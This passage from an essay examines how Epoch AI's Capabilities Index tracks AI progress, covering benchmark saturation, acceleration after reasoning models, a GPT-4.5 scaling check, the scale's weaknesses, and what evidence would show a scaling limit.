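The slope determines how soon a benchmark fills up. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If models improved by the same number of points each year, ARC-AGI scores would cover that range in well under half the time, and the flattening that followed would not be evidence that models were improving more slowly.

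### What the joined scale shows

Epoch AI's index, in data from September 2026, puts the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113 and the original GPT-4 at 126. In the 13 months after GPT-4's release, the best score rose only to 127.6, for GPT-4 Turbo. This supports Marcus's claim from April 2024 that progress was slowing. Because the index draws on many benchmarks, including some that were far from full, a lack of room on MMLU can't explain the whole pause. But the pause doesn't show what a much larger training run would have done.

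The best models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the later trend to models released up to June 2026, and it puts the best score at about 166 in mid-September. GPT-6 Astra, which testers were already using that month, scored 166. This is a fair check for a recent slowdown, but a lenient one, because the forecast's 90% range was about 162 to 171.

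Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more carefully whether the pace of progress changed. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, checks how well each predicts the following six months, then adds one more model and repeats. This comes closer to forecasting than leaving out one model at a time, as the Entropic Thoughts essay did with merge rates, because every prediction is about later models.

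Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, showing no sign of a faster pace. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has prepared them for. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to rule out a change in pace.

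The scale also allows a rough test of GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues model capability as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k · ln(compute) + b

The constant b rises as methods improve. The paper estimates k at between 0.12 and 0.20, using three families of Meta's Llama models in which the training recipe stayed the same while the size changed. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, which should raise its score by 0.30 to 0.50. On the paper's scale, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gain of 0.32.

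GPT-4.5 therefore gained about as much as expected from its extra compute, though at the low end of the range. This agrees with tmychow's extrapolation from Llama models. The comparison covers many subjects besides coding, and both compute figures are guesses, so it can't rule out a modest shortfall. But it is evidence against a complete failure of scaling, which would have left the two models with equal scores.

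Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models across all developers gained 0.55 units a year, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. Compute presumably accounts for much of the rest. The split is very uncertain, since the estimates for better methods range from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Weak points of a joined scale

An overall index could keep rising after coding stopped improving, if mathematics improved fast enough. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but scored 167 on software engineering.

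Epoch AI's separate software index does not solve this problem. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The index can therefore show that one company's models are unusually good at software, or that a single model made a jump, but not whether the growth of software ability as a whole has slowed.

SWE-bench Verified fits the common scale poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. When they used scores to predict METR's time horizons, the common scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For models held back for checking, predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than guessing the average.

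The scale's units come from the formula, not from an independent measure of ability. The essay *General capability* compares this with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. A steady gain of 14 points a year means steady progress only if the logistic curve is right. The curve also assumes that a strong enough model can score 100%, so a benchmark with many impossible tasks will make the strongest models look closer together than they are.

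A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. The fit improves as more models are tested, and Epoch AI warns that a model's index can therefore shift slightly even when its own scores haven't changed. A chart that mixes index values from different dates could show a small change in the trend that didn't happen.

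Real changes in the pace of progress are hard to detect quickly. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace, and their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They ran no such test for slowdowns. Until someone does, a few months of weaker results on the index should be treated as weak evidence of a slowdown.

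The index also doesn't measure whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Models can improve quickly, and the index can rise, while their work is still not good enough for anyone to accept.

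### Evidence that would indicate a scaling limit

If scaling had reached a true limit, a model trained with much more compute would gain far less than earlier results predicted, and no fault in the test would explain the shortfall. The case for a limit in coding would be strong if all of the following held:

- The strongest models from several developers had stopped improving on more than one benchmark, with plenty of room left, and reviewers had found the unsolved tasks sound and fully specified.
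- The scores were flat in log-odds as well as in percentage points, and there were enough tasks and models to detect a continued rise.
- Testers had used the same version of each benchmark, the same scaffold and the same number of attempts throughout.
- Training compute had grown by a known and large factor, such as ten, and the supply of good training data had grown with it.
- The larger model had missed a forecast that its developer made in advance from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on HumanEval.
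- A second developer had found the same shortfall, and neither better data nor more reasoning training had restored the gains. If reasoning training did restore them, the limit would apply to pretraining alone.
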